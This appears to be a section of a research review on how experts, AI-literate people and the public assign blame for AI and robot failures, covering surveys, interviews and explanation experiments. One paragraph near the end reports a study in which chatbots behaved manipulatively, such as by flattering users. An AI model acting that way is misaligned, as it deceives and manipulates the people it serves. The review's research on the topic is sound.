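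In one experiment, Bigman and colleagues gave 737 participants one of two descriptions of the same algorithm. Half read that it was "just like a human being", with tastes and opinions of its own, and the other half read that it was a tool that performs calculations. Participants rated the humanlike version as more prejudiced (60 against 46 out of 100), but both versions provoked the same outrage (52). The researchers suggest that people's tendency to trust and forgive machines that seem human offset the effect of the greater perceived prejudice. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found that people wanted more strongly to punish discrimination by a humanlike algorithm (4.97) than by an ordinary one (4.43), though less than by a person (5.52).

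Neither experiment separated blame for the maker from blame for the machine, as a test of the claim would need to do. *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (2026), which studied reactions to businesses whose algorithms discriminate, comes somewhat closer. Members of legally protected groups responded more negatively when an algorithm seemed to sort people into social categories as humans do. If the claim were right, a humanlike algorithm would be expected to shield the business instead, and in some other experiments people who perceive more mind in an AI system do tend to blame the company less. A further complication is that *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that discrimination increased blame for an AI system's developer and user but not for the system itself.

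Bigman and colleagues' results count against the assumption that people who blame a machine less must blame somebody else more. The ratings in their studies did not have to add up to a fixed total. Participants who had learned of the discrimination were less outraged when an algorithm was responsible than when a sexist employee was, but they never condemned the company significantly more.

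## Physicians, AI researchers and AI-literate consumers compared with the public

Few researchers have asked experts and the public the same questions about AI failures. In a survey published in 2021, Dhruv Khullar and colleagues asked American physicians and members of the public whom they would hold responsible for a medical error when the patient's care had involved AI.

| Held responsible | Public | Physicians |
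|---|---|---|
| Physician | 66.0% | 57.3% |
| Vendor of the AI system | 32.9% | 43.8% |
| Healthcare organisation | 22.6% | 29.2% |

The columns add up to more than 100 per cent, so respondents could name more than one party. Most people in both groups named the physician, though the public did so more often (p = 0.020). Physicians were more likely to name the vendor, the company that sells the system (p = 0.004). They also named the hospital or other healthcare organisation more often, but that difference was of borderline significance (p = 0.05).

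Physicians held the maker responsible more often than the public did, as the common belief predicts, but this may reflect their knowledge of hospitals rather than of AI. Their expertise is in medicine, and a cardiologist may know less about machine learning than a patient who programs for a living. But physicians know, for instance, that a doctor may have only minutes to check a recommendation from software that somebody else chose. In the Path Model's terms, they may think the doctor had less capacity to prevent the error than the public assumes. Physicians' answers also did not differ by specialty. If familiarity with AI explained their answers, the specialties that use it most might have stood out, although there may have been too few physicians in each specialty to tell.

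Physicians also have a personal interest in the answer, since patients can sue them. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatry, one physician asked "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" Another expected that if a patient died by suicide, the psychiatrist would be at fault for trusting the machine. Self-interest can't fully explain physicians' views, because 57 per cent of those in Khullar's survey still held physicians responsible. In a survey of radiologists cited in *How, for whom, and in what contexts will artificial intelligence be adopted*, most similarly thought that physicians should be liable when they use AI tools, and 41 per cent wanted vendors to share at least some responsibility for tools certified by the US Food and Drug Administration.

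*Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a systematic review, found no clear consensus among physicians on who should be legally responsible for AI mistakes. For example, a study in Oman pointed to shared liability between physicians and manufacturers, while an international survey pointed mainly to physicians.

Asking physicians about an AI error outside medicine, such as one made by a hiring algorithm, could help separate the effect of their knowledge from that of their self-interest. But a survey about legal liability would not show whether physicians blame the machine less than the public does, because an AI system cannot be liable. The public's answers may also be out of date. They probably come from a survey of 926 people that, according to HealthDay (2022), Khullar's team carried out in December 2019, almost three years before ChatGPT came out.

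### AI researchers and machine experience

AI researchers know the technology itself, so they are a better group for testing whether expertise lowers perceived mind. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 of them in May 2024, along with 825 American adults chosen to match the population on age, sex, ethnicity and politics. They defined subjective experience as the ability to perceive and feel from a single point of view, which is close to what Gray and colleagues called experience. Some respondents gave the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by certain dates, and respondents also gave the probability that none ever would. The median answers were:

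| An AI system with subjective experience exists | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Already (2024) | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

Dreksler and colleagues combined each person's answers about when AI might have a mind into a single forecast and found no significant difference between AI researchers and the public (p = 0.38). The only clear difference was that the public were more likely to say it would never happen. If technical knowledge led people to think that a machine could not have a mind, the researchers should have been more likely to say so.

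The groups differed more over whether what an AI system can do shows that it has subjective experience. Most of the public thought an AI system would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. Most researchers did not think it necessary for any of the tasks listed. So a layperson who hears that a chatbot is a good therapist may conclude that it has feelings, while a researcher is less likely to. Expertise may therefore affect judgements about a particular impressive system more than opinions about AI in general.

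Dreksler and colleagues asked respondents to suppose they were confident that an AI system had subjective experience. Strong majorities of both groups agreed that such a system should be held accountable for its actions. This fits the idea that people consider it appropriate to blame a machine that has a mind. But the system was hypothetical and had harmed nobody, and the question didn't mention its maker. Agency is also a likelier basis for blame than experience, since agency was the trait closely associated with deserving punishment in Gray and colleagues' survey.

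AI researchers were less demanding of developers than the public was. Seventeen per cent agreed that developers should never choose to build AI systems with subjective experience, compared with 41 per cent of the public. Sixty-eight per cent wanted developers to start adding safeguards now, compared with 85 per cent of the public, and 41 per cent wanted immediate regulation, compared with 66 per cent. Since obligation matters in the Path Model, people who ask less of developers beforehand might also blame them less afterwards, which would contradict the common belief. This is a guess, because the questions were about future systems with subjective experience, and the researchers had a professional interest in avoiding bans and regulation.

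The AI researchers surveyed may also be unrepresentative of their field. Dreksler and colleagues invited people who had published at leading AI venues in 2022, and only 6.2 per cent of the 9,407 who received the email took part. The invitation gave the topic only as AI, so people with strong views on machine consciousness had no special reason to accept, but those who accepted may differ from their colleagues in other ways. Unlike the public sample, the researcher sample wasn't restricted to Americans, so nationality may explain some of the differences between the groups.

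In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts on AI risk rated seven parties' responsibility for addressing 24 risks. The study took place in late 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's. Developers of general-purpose AI got median ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all the risks, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. Users and members of the public affected by AI got at most a moderate rating. One expert wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

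Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility in terms of obligation, capability and causal influence, much the same things observers consider in the Path Model. But their experts were judging who should prevent future harm, before anyone was at fault. All seven parties were human institutions or roles, so the experts couldn't assign responsibility to a machine. The study also had no comparison group of laypeople, and people who join a panel on AI risk are probably more worried about it than the average author at an AI conference. Experts who build AI and experts who study its dangers may disagree about makers' responsibility as much as either group disagrees with the public.

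### People who find AI magical

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) measured people's knowledge of AI with tests rather than self-ratings in six of their seven studies. They wrote a 25-question test for three of these and used a 17-question test written by Claude and ChatGPT in the other three. The remaining study compared 27 countries using published data on AI education, skills and jobs. All seven measured people's willingness to use AI or how much they already used it, and none measured blame.

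People who knew less about AI were generally more eager to use it. Undergraduates who scored lower on AI knowledge were more willing to use AI for their assignments, and low scorers in another study reported having used it more over the previous six months. Of 301 people whom Tully and colleagues polled online, 64 per cent predicted the opposite, that people who knew more about AI would want to use it more.

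Tully and colleagues propose that people who know little about AI are more willing to use it because it seems magical to them. For example, if a program predicts how funny people will find a joke, someone who knows little about AI may think it must have a sense of humour, while someone who knows more may see pattern matching. In one study, seeing AI as magical helped to explain statistically the link between low AI literacy and willingness to use AI. In another, a feeling of awe was a further step in that link.

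This evidence is correlational, but another experiment supports it. Tully and colleagues varied whether participants thought a set of tasks called for distinctly human qualities. Less knowledgeable people were again more willing to let AI do the tasks when they seemed to need such qualities, but more knowledgeable people were more willing when they did not. This reversal makes it harder to argue that less knowledgeable people simply like all technology more.

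Tully and colleagues' account plausibly explains how technical knowledge could make people perceive less of a mind in AI, although people can find AI magical without thinking it has a mind. The account also agrees with Dreksler and colleagues' finding that researchers are less inclined to think human tasks require human experience.

The effect on blame is harder to predict, because people with higher AI literacy also tended to see AI as more capable, and capability is closer to agency than to experience. If learning about AI makes a system seem less able to feel but better at planning and deciding, people could be just as ready to blame the machine, or readier. They could also expect more of the company that built it.

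### AI literacy and blame

Few researchers have directly tested whether people who know more about AI blame different parties. In *Where Responsibility Lies in Human-AI decision making* (Tsumura and Yamada, 2025), 588 participants judged who was responsible when help from an AI system or robot failed. Participants with prior knowledge of AI and robots held both the system and its developer or provider more responsible than other participants did.

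This result counts against the common belief, because the more knowledgeable participants still held the AI system responsible. Perhaps people who know about AI expect more of it and are harder on everyone involved when it fails. Or they may have used "responsible" in one sense for the system and another for its developer. Among the Norwegian technology workers, greater self-rated knowledge was associated with relatively less outrage at an algorithm, so the two studies point in different directions, although outrage and responsibility are different judgements.

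The result is possible because responsibility isn't a fixed quantity. In *When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame?*, Schoenherr and Thomson (2024) asked university students to rate the responsibility of the operator, the developer and the AI for automation failures, and the three ratings added up to more than 100 per cent. Schoenherr and Thomson took this as a sign that the students were not being wholly rational. But it isn't irrational to hold two people fully responsible for the same accident, as when one driver runs a red light and hits another who is speeding.

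Interviews suggest that knowledge may lead people to blame the user instead. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants discussed scenarios in which an AI system failed to do what somebody wanted. Some blamed the programmer as the cause of anything the technology does. They included people who didn't use AI or knew little about it, so this view evidently doesn't require technical training. More experienced users often blamed the person in the scenario for prompting the AI badly, much as the experienced Windows users in Vishwanath and LaVail's study blamed other users.

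Thinking about the people behind an AI system doesn't necessarily lead someone to blame its developer more. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, participants who mentioned an AI system's developer or user when explaining their judgement blamed the system less than other participants did, but they didn't blame the developer more.

No published study seems to have tested whether taking an AI course changes whom people blame. The closest is an experiment in which students answered questions with help from ChatGPT. According to *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, those who used it freely tended to claim credit for correct answers and hold the AI responsible for mistakes, which is the self-serving bias that Moon and Nass studied. Students prompted to reflect on their decisions showed less of this bias. Reflection may have reminded them that they had chosen whether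 to accept the AI's advice, but it didn't teach them how the AI worked.

### How developers see their own responsibility

People who build AI systems have technical knowledge that physicians may lack, but they too have a stake in who gets blamed. In interviews, they often accept responsibility for their own part of the work but are less willing to accept it for what happens afterwards.

*Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) is a small interview study with developers, who all agreed that no system can be completely free of faults. Five worried that their own systems might do harm, and most could name something their organisation had done to prevent it. But they ultimately passed the responsibility on to their users. They tended to think about responsibility in terms of money, customers and the law more than ethics, although one developer of healthcare AI felt directly responsible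 for the well-being of some users. Developers in *This is Just a Prototype* felt most responsible for tasks like finding bugs and meeting project goals. They also had ethical concerns, but didn't consider them relevant to the work they were doing.

A narrow view of responsibility is easier to maintain when many teams build a system together. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes interviews by Widder and Nafus in which engineers saw their work as one module in a chain of components and services. When people take responsibility only for the components under their direct control, they may ignore harm elsewhere in the chain. In the voice scam, the engineers who trained the voice model and the company that deployed it might each leave the problem of fraud to the other.

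Some developers explain their position by saying they lack control. In *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021), AI designers and developers disagreed about who is accountable for decisions based on an AI system's recommendations. One said, "Whether the [system] works in 10 years, it's not under our control". This resembles Matthias's argument about the adaptive elevator, and under the Path Model it would be a good excuse if it were true. But developers still control other safeguards. They can test a system before release, and interviewees in the same study considered testing important for accountability.

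Together, the interviews and the medical surveys suggest that a person's role may affect whom they blame at least as much as their technical knowledge does. Physicians, who use AI systems, are more likely than the public to hold vendors responsible, while many developers pass responsibility to users. Both groups know things the public doesn't, but each tends to place more responsibility on others than an outsider might. The interviews do not show that developers blame makers less than laypeople would, because the researchers did not ask laypeople the same questions.

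Some practitioners do hold people responsible. *Understanding AI and power* reports interviews with AI practitioners in richer and poorer countries. One of its main themes is that AI is a technology shaped by people rather than an autonomous system, and that its harms reflect human intentions and power. These practitioners come closest to the common belief that experts blame people rather than the AI. But they were talking about AI's effects on society, and it is easier to say that "people" are responsible for those than to accept the blame for a particular failure.

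Developers' responses to failures are also discouraging. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examines a database of AI incidents whose founders hoped companies would report what had gone wrong so that others could avoid the same mistakes, as happens in aviation. None of the responses in the database seemed to have come directly from a developer or deployer. The 5 out of 163 that met the study's core definition of a response lacked the technical detail other developers would need to learn from them. Companies may stay silent because they think somebody else is to blame, but a company that knew it was at fault would also stay silent if it feared a lawsuit.

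## Experiments that explain the system before asking who is to blame

A survey that compares physicians or developers with the public can't separate the effect of what people know from the effect of the jobs they do. Researchers can separate the two in an experiment by randomly choosing who gets information about how a system reached its output. In most such experiments, the information comes from explainable AI, a set of techniques for showing why a system produced a particular result.

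Explainable AI is also supposed to help people hold someone to account. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha set out the argument in *Blaming Humans and Machines*. If nobody can see why a system rejected a job applicant, it is hard to say who is at fault. An explanation should let people trace the decision back to the developer or the company, and so make them less likely to blame the machine. This prediction is much the same as the common belief about expertise. The paper tests the argument in three studies with 1,153 people in the US.

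### A reason for the rejection

In the hiring study, participants read about Taylor, a junior software developer who applied to a firm called Systemy and was rejected by its AI hiring system. Some participants saw a rejection email that gave no reason. In other versions, the email gave the reason as either her lack of experience or her being a woman.

The two hospital studies had the same design. An AI system classified a patient named Taylor as non-critical, and after eight hours in the emergency room she either got a prescription or died. Participants received either no reason for the classification, an ordinary reason (she had no pre-existing conditions) or a discriminatory reason (her sex or, in some versions of the larger study, her race).

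Participants then rated how much blame the AI system, its developer and the firm or hospital each deserved, from 0 to 6. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha call the firm and the hospital "users", but both are deployers.

| Study | Explanation | AI system | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring (209 people) | None | 3.25 | 3.51 | 3.91 |
| | Ordinary | 2.68 | 3.78 | 3.90 |
| | Discriminatory | 3.18 | 5.25 | 5.07 |
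| Hospital (406 people) | None | 3.62 | 4.27 | 4.74 |
| | Ordinary | 3.04 | 3.96 | 4.54 |
| | Discriminatory | 3.71 | 4.96 | 5.06 |
| Hospital (538 people) | None | 3.05 | 3.88 | 4.65 |
| | Ordinary | 3.19 | 4.02 | 4.69 |
| | Discriminatory | 3.17 | 4.88 | 4.93 |

An ordinary explanation did not significantly change how much participants blamed anyone, although they did notice it. When asked whether the system had explained its decision, participants who saw an explanation gave ratings 1.5 to 2.1 points higher than those who saw none.

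The discriminatory explanation had a much larger effect on blame for the humans, but hardly changed blame for the machine. Compared with no explanation, it raised blame for the developer by 1.7 points in the hiring study and by 0.7 and 1.0 points in the hospital studies. Blame for the deployer rose by 1.2 points in the hiring study but by only 0.3 points in the hospital studies, where the increase was not significant in either study alone.

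Participants blamed the machine more when the patient died, so they were not simply unwilling to adjust their view of it. In the larger hospital study, her death raised blame by 0.8 points for both the AI system and the hospital, and by a little under half a point for the developer. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha suggest that people don't hold a prejudiced reason against a machine because they see it as incapable of prejudice, as Bigman and colleagues had proposed.

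The Path Model offers a simple account of the rest. The explanation "because she is a woman" is evidence that somebody built or approved a system that should never have gone into use. "Because she lacks experience" gives an observer no new reason to blame the developer, since it doesn't show that anyone failed. An explanation helped participants find a culprit only if it revealed wrongdoing.

This is a problem for the hope that explainable AI will keep companies accountable, because developers largely control what an explanation reveals. Few companies would program their software to state that it had rejected someone for being a woman. Real hiring systems also tend to discriminate indirectly, as Amazon's did when it marked down certain phrases, and a company could truthfully explain such a decision in terms that sound harmless. An investigator with access to the system might still learn a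 lot from a good explanation, but these studies only measured the reactions of people who read one sentence.

### A poisonous mushroom

In *Moral reasoning in a digital age*, Mara, Leichtmann and colleagues (2024) had people use an AI system before judging it. In their first experiment, 410 participants looked at 15 photographs of mushrooms and decided which ones they would pick to eat. An app called Forestly classified each mushroom. About half saw only the classification. The others also saw a heat map of the parts of the photograph that had influenced it most, along with example images that the system treated as similar.

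Participants then imagined picking a mushroom on the app's recommendation and giving it to a friend, who fell ill. They rated how much they blamed the AI and themselves, from 1 to 7. Those who had seen explanations blamed the AI less (3.72 against 4.15), a small but statistically significant difference of 0.25 standard deviations. They blamed themselves slightly more (5.53 against 5.34), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

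The result did not replicate in a follow-up with 501 people. Mara and colleagues turned the task into a game and tested three kinds of explanation separately: the heat map, the example images, and highlighted regions with labels naming what the system had detected there. None of them significantly changed how much participants blamed the AI or themselves. The three groups that saw explanations blamed the AI a little less than the group that saw none, by 0.06 to 0.12 standard deviations. But with about 125 people per group, the follow-up had at best an even chance of detecting an effect as small as the original, so it doesn't show that the first result was a fluke.

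The follow-up also asked about other parties. Participants blamed themselves (4.74) and the AI (4.63) about equally, the developers less (4.27) and the friend least (3.70). When they explained their ratings, most wrote about what somebody should or could have done. One participant wrote that they could have asked an expert to look at the mushroom. Others thought the developers should check their app, or the friend should have checked what he was eating.

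In the Path Model, these are judgements about obligation and capacity, and Mara and colleagues take them as support for the model. But the support comes mostly from the written comments. Participants rated whether they could have recognised the mistake, but did not rate anyone's obligations. Those who thought they could have recognised it blamed themselves only slightly more (a correlation of 0.17).

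Perceived mind was even more weakly related to blame. Participants who thought that the AI had free will or a mind of its own were no more likely than others to blame it (correlations of 0.02 and 0.01). They were more likely to call it "responsible for its actions", and people who called it responsible tended to blame it more (0.30). Mara and colleagues conclude that perceived mind is indirectly associated with blame. But an indirect association of any size should show up in the overall correlations, which are close to zero.

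### Why the results may differ

The two sets of experiments found more similar effects than their headline results suggest. In the hiring study and the smaller hospital study, an ordinary explanation reduced blame of the AI by about 0.27 standard deviations, almost the same as in the first mushroom experiment. Only the mushroom result was significant, because its groups had about 200 people each, compared with about 70 in the hiring study and 135 in the hospital study. In both projects, the last and largest study found little or no reduction. Weighted by sample size, the five comparisons average a reduction of about 0.15 standard deviations, or a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. The explanations were too varied for that average to mean much, but it suggests that any real effect is small.

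Any real difference may come from the kind of explanation. The reason in Taylor's email was easy to understand, but nobody could check it. A heat map lets users see that the system has focused on the grass instead of the mushroom's cap. Mara and colleagues argue that a visible mismatch like this makes it harder to scapegoat the AI, since the user had a chance to notice the problem. Participants in the mushroom study had also seen an explanation for each of their 15 photographs, whereas Taylor's case came with a single sentence. But the mushroom that poisoned the friend was imaginary, so nobody saw an explanation of the mistake they were judging.

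Participants' role in the harm also differed. In the mushroom experiments, they imagined that they had poisoned a friend, so they had some guilt to shift on to the app. Those who read about Taylor were onlookers, with no actions of their own to excuse. The measures probably don't explain the difference in results, because both teams used separate ratings on seven-point scales.

### Where the blame went

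In the first mushroom experiment, explanations reduced blame for the AI by 0.43 points and raised self-blame by 0.19 at most. Participants did not rate the developers, so the experiment could not detect whether some of the blame shifted to them. Participants in the follow-up did rate the developers, but explanations hardly reduced blame for the AI, so the results could show little about where that blame went.

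It did show that people who blamed the AI more also blamed the developers more (0.63), the opposite of what one would expect if people shifted blame from one to the other. These participants were not simply inclined to blame everyone, because those who blamed the AI more did not blame themselves more.

The ratings of Taylor's case support the same conclusion. In the two studies where an ordinary explanation seemed to reduce blame for the AI, blame for the developer rose by 0.3 points in one and fell by 0.3 in the other, and blame for the deployer stayed the same or fell slightly. If these explanations did reduce blame for the AI, most of that blame does not seem to have shifted to the developer or deployer.

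The participants' own reasons give the maker a larger role. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha read and sorted the justifications that 993 people gave for how much they blamed the AI system:

- The 443 who mentioned its programming, or the people who had programmed it, blamed the AI about a point less than others did and blamed the developer half a point more.
- The 174 who rejected the whole idea of blaming a machine blamed the AI 1.4 points less, but they did not blame the developer more. If anything, they blamed the developer slightly less.

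(The researchers' simpler method, a keyword search that lumped together every mention of a developer or deployer, mostly missed this difference.)

People who say "somebody programmed it to do that" and people who say "you can't blame software" both excuse the machine, but they tend to view the maker differently. The common belief about expertise does not distinguish between these two reasons. The evidence is only a correlation, and people may have thought of their reasons after deciding whom to blame. But the study and the version of the story alone accounted for 3 per cent of the variation in blame for the AI, and adding the justifications raised that to 44 per cent.

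### How far an explanation can replace expertise

An explanation of one decision is very different from an engineer's knowledge of how teams collect data, which tests are cheap to run, and which failures recur. If expertise affects how much people blame the maker, it probably does so through this broader knowledge.

The explanations in Taylor's case contained nothing of the sort. Participants also rated how responsible each party was for ensuring that the decision was correct, and the explanations had almost no effect on these ratings. They assigned more of this duty to developers and deployers than to the AI system, regardless of what they had read. An expert might also learn more from the same explanation than a layperson would. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha suggest that technically trained people who see an explanation might direct blame elsewhere, but they did not recruit any to test this.

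The larger hospital study did include something more like a lesson. Some participants read that the system had learned whom to prioritise from past decisions, without explicit rules from its developers. This is the fact on which Matthias based his responsibility gap, and an expert would take it for granted. It barely changed how far participants thought that the developer controlled the decision, and it did not affect blame. Two sentences may simply be too weak a treatment. (Other researchers have been blunter and told people outright that a robot was only following its program.)

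### Teaching people how AI works

Longer lessons might do better. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, recommends teaching people how chatbots produce their answers, partly to stop them from treating chatbots as human. It cites the AI researcher Murray Shanahan's advice to step back from the conversation occasionally and remember how the system works.

Some evidence suggests that a short lesson does not reduce how much mind people attribute to AI. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 Americans without specialist knowledge to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes, or no video. One explained how a large language model generates text, another presented such models as tools, and the third presented them as companions. Participants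 then rated, from 1 to 7, how far the models had each of 40 mental capacities.

The companion video raised these ratings (2.76 on average, against 2.40 in the other groups combined), but the mechanical video didn't lower them. Ratings of capacities like feeling tired could hardly fall, because nearly everyone had already answered 1. But ratings of cognitive capacities like reasoning and remembering, which are close to perceived agency, still averaged about 4.5 in the groups that had not seen the companion video, so they had room to fall. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in a second study with 604 people, though neither study measured blame. In the second study, viewers of the mechanical video also relied less on answers that contradicted themselves, so the video did affect them even though it didn't change their view of the model's mind.

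A more active lesson can at least raise people's confidence in their knowledge. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants played the part of a language model in training. Afterwards, they rated their own AI literacy higher than a control group did (55.2 against 51.4, a difference of nearly 0.6 standard deviations). The experiment studied resistance to persuasion, but the same lesson could easily precede questions about blame.

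*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an experiment that teaches people about AI and then asks them about blame. The participants were Americans with no computing degree who had never taken an AI course. Most of the 815 people in the final sample read seven or eight pages explaining either language models or recommendation systems, in humanlike or plain wording, and all of them had to pass a comprehension test. Before and after reading, they ranked the user, the "developer or deployer" and the AI system from most to least responsible in six scenarios, such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours.

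The rankings barely changed. The largest changes were among the 162 people who read the plainly worded pages about language models. Their average rank for the user went from 1.85 to 1.75, where 1 means most responsible, while the AI system went from 2.18 to 2.25 and the developer or deployer from 1.97 to 2.01. If this group learned to hold the AI system less responsible, they held the user more responsible instead, as experienced users did in other studies. But none of these changes is significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested, and humanlike wording made no clear difference to any of the rankings.

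Hou and colleagues designed the experiment to test wording, so it has limits as a test of teaching. There was no comparison group that read nothing, and the scenarios before and after reading were different, so even a clear change might have come from the scenarios. Like a fixed-sum allocation, ranking would also miss a participant who came to think worse of all three parties. The rest of the lesson gave readers reasons to excuse the machine, but one of the articles about language models also said that nobody fully understands how such models work, which could excuse the maker too.

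Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. After one sitting, they were clearly more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, but their rankings of who was responsible did not change significantly either. Opinions about AI in general seem easier to shift than judgements about who is responsible for a particular mistake.

People may need to learn something about the maker's conduct before they blame the maker more. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), participants saw chatbots behave manipulatively, such as by flattering the user. Many of those who noticed the manipulation and considered it deceptive held the company's design choices responsible. Those who missed it or thought it normal more often named the model or the user. This resembles the reaction to Taylor's discriminatory rejection, though here the researchers did not control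 who noticed. A course on how companies design, test and release their products might therefore change blame more than one on how a neural network works, but no published experiment seems to have compared the two.

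## Robots described as autonomous or as programmed

Telling people that a robot acts on its own, or only follows its program, can change whom they blame more than a few pages about how AI works, which have little effect. Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan of North Carolina State University showed 164 people several scenarios of workplace accidents involving a human and a robot. According to the university's press release, *Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame Robots?*, participants usually blamed the human if the human was operating the robot, and the robot if it was autonomous and the human was only monitoring it. The paper's abstract gives a slightly more cautious account, in which participants blamed an autonomous robot almost as much as the human, and a non-autonomous robot almost as little as environmental factors.

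However, the human's job changed along with the robot. Someone who monitors a machine has less control than someone who operates it, so the Path Model predicts less blame for the human even if nobody thinks the robot has a mind. Participants also divided the blame among the human, the robot and the environment. If the shares had to add up to a fixed total, some of the shift may come from that format.

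Kim and Hinds (2006) found a similar effect among people who worked with a robot themselves. Participants blamed the robot more, relative to themselves and other participants, when it was highly autonomous, even though its autonomous behaviour did not directly contribute to the task. Later accounts of the study disagree about whether the robot also got more credit for successes. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* reports that it did, while Horstmann and Krämer (2022), in *The Fundamental Attribution Error in Human-Robot Interaction*, report that it did not.

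A robot's appearance can also affect how much people blame it. Hinds and colleagues found that people blamed a humanlike robot more than a machinelike one for a failed task.

### The same accident with a different label

In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) wrote 24 short accident scenarios set in places such as hospitals and factories. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in what they called the device. In one scenario, a worker is repairing a conveyor belt at a car plant when a metal rod impales his or her shoulder. Either "an autonomous fabrication robot" or "a fabrication machine" is moving the rod. Each participant read eight different scenarios, four with a robot and four with a machine.

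The table shows how much higher the average ratings were for a robot than for a machine, on seven-point scales.

| | First experiment (145 people) | Second experiment (143 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived agency | +0.27 | +0.30 |
| Perceived experience | not measured | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Blame for the device | +0.29 | +0.35 |
| Blame for the safety manager | +0.03 (not significant) | not measured |

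Changing only the device's label had small but consistent effects on agency and blame. Because the label combined "autonomous" with "robot", the experiments can't show which word mattered. The blame score also partly measured causal responsibility, since one of its three questions was whether the device had caused the accident.

In both experiments, the difference in perceived agency statistically accounted for about half of the difference in blame. Perceived experience accounted for none of it, and could hardly have done so, because participants thought that both robots and machines had almost no capacity to feel. Dawtry and Callan acknowledge that perceived experience might matter for a robot that people believe has feelings.

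Dawtry and Callan did not test the reverse order, in which people blame the robot and then attribute agency to it. They considered this unlikely because they saw no reason for people to blame a robot more than a machine for the same harm unless the robot already seemed more of an agent. The theories Guglielmo reviews suggest a possible reason, which is that the word "robot" might make people uneasy, and this unease might influence their ratings of both blame and agency.

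The third experiment partly answers this objection. Its 282 participants read about ABTAC, an armed humanoid robot, and rated its agency before they learned of any harm. Some read a description in which the robot had better sensors, was better at recognising people and had less human oversight. Participants then read that ABTAC had fired its machine gun, in circumstances that were not fully clear, during a raid to capture or kill a terrorist, and that a civilian girl had died.

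Participants saw much more agency in the sophisticated version (4.24 against 3.15 out of 7) and blamed it somewhat more (3.53 against 2.95). They rated its agency before learning of the girl's death, so they couldn't have inflated those ratings to justify blaming it. But a robot that recognises people well is also better able to avoid shooting a girl, which the Path Model treats as a matter of capacity. Participants may have blamed the robot for failing to do what the description said it could do, without attributing much of a mind to it.

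### Telling people that a robot was programmed

Horstmann and Krämer tested whether knowing just the most basic technical fact about a robot, that its behaviour comes from its program, makes a difference. Their 394 participants believed they were interacting live over the internet with Pepper, a humanoid robot, but they were watching recorded videos. They saw a short film about soil, and Pepper then asked them ten deliberately difficult questions, such as "How big are sand grains?" After every two answers, it either praised them warmly or said things like "I am impressed by how bad you are at this."

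Before the quiz, about half the participants read that Pepper decided freely what to say. The others read that a human programmer had specified the feedback in advance and that Pepper had no choice. Afterwards, participants rated statements such as "The robot Pepper is responsible for the content of the feedback" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

Those who thought Pepper decided freely rated its responsibility at 1.97 on average, compared with 1.48 among those who thought a programmer had written the feedback. The difference is 0.63 standard deviations, much larger than any effect of the explanations in the mushroom or hospital studies. The second group also perceived less agency in Pepper (1.90 against 2.43). Both groups' average responsibility ratings were on the "disagree" side of the scale, so most people apparently did not hold the robot responsible for what it said,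 even when they read that it made up its own mind.

Horstmann and Krämer nevertheless conclude that participants may have made the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain behaviour by someone's character and overlook the situation. They base this on how much participants liked the robot. Participants rated a rude Pepper far less sociable than a kind one (2.27 against 3.88 out of 5), and knowing that a programmer had written the insults did not significantly raise the rude robot's rating. But people can find a robot unpleasant without holding it responsible. Some of the sociability ratings simply asked whether Pepper was polite, and an insult is impolite regardless of who wrote it.

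Edwards and Edwards, in *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?*, tested whether people infer a robot's real opinions from what somebody has told it to say. They showed 231 Americans a one-minute speech for or against legalising medical marijuana, given by either the robot Pepper or a human. They told viewers that the speaker had either chosen the position or been assigned it. Viewers then guessed what the speaker truly believed, from 1 (opposes legalisation) to 7 (supports it).

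When the speaker was assigned a position, viewers rated the human's true belief at an average of 5.31 after a speech in favour and 4.00 after a speech against. For the robot, Pepper, the averages were 5.63 and 2.48. Viewers therefore treated an assigned speech as stronger evidence of the robot's beliefs than of the person's, and they were more confident in their judgements of the robot.

Edwards and Edwards point out that this answer may not be a naive mistake. A person can argue for something without believing it, whereas a robot may have no attitude apart from what its program makes it say. Someone who understood this would also answer that the robot "believes" its speech. Viewers did form a better impression of Pepper when the unpopular speech was assigned than when Pepper had chosen the position (4.71 against 3.91 out of 7), an allowance they did not make for the human.

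Horstmann and Krämer's participants did not make that allowance for Pepper either, perhaps because it had insulted them personally. Neither result shows that people who know about a robot's programming still blame it, since Edwards and Edwards did not measure blame. They do cite an experiment by Wortham and colleagues in which people who received clear information about how a robot made its decisions still explained the outcomes in terms of what the robot was thinking. People can evidently know how a machine works and still describe it in mental terms, as most of the computer science students did in 1995.

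Horstmann and Krämer also measured participants' affinity for technology and how much control they felt they had when using it. Neither had a significant effect. But people can have an affinity for technology without knowing much about it. An expert might have assumed that a programmer was behind the feedback regardless of the instructions.

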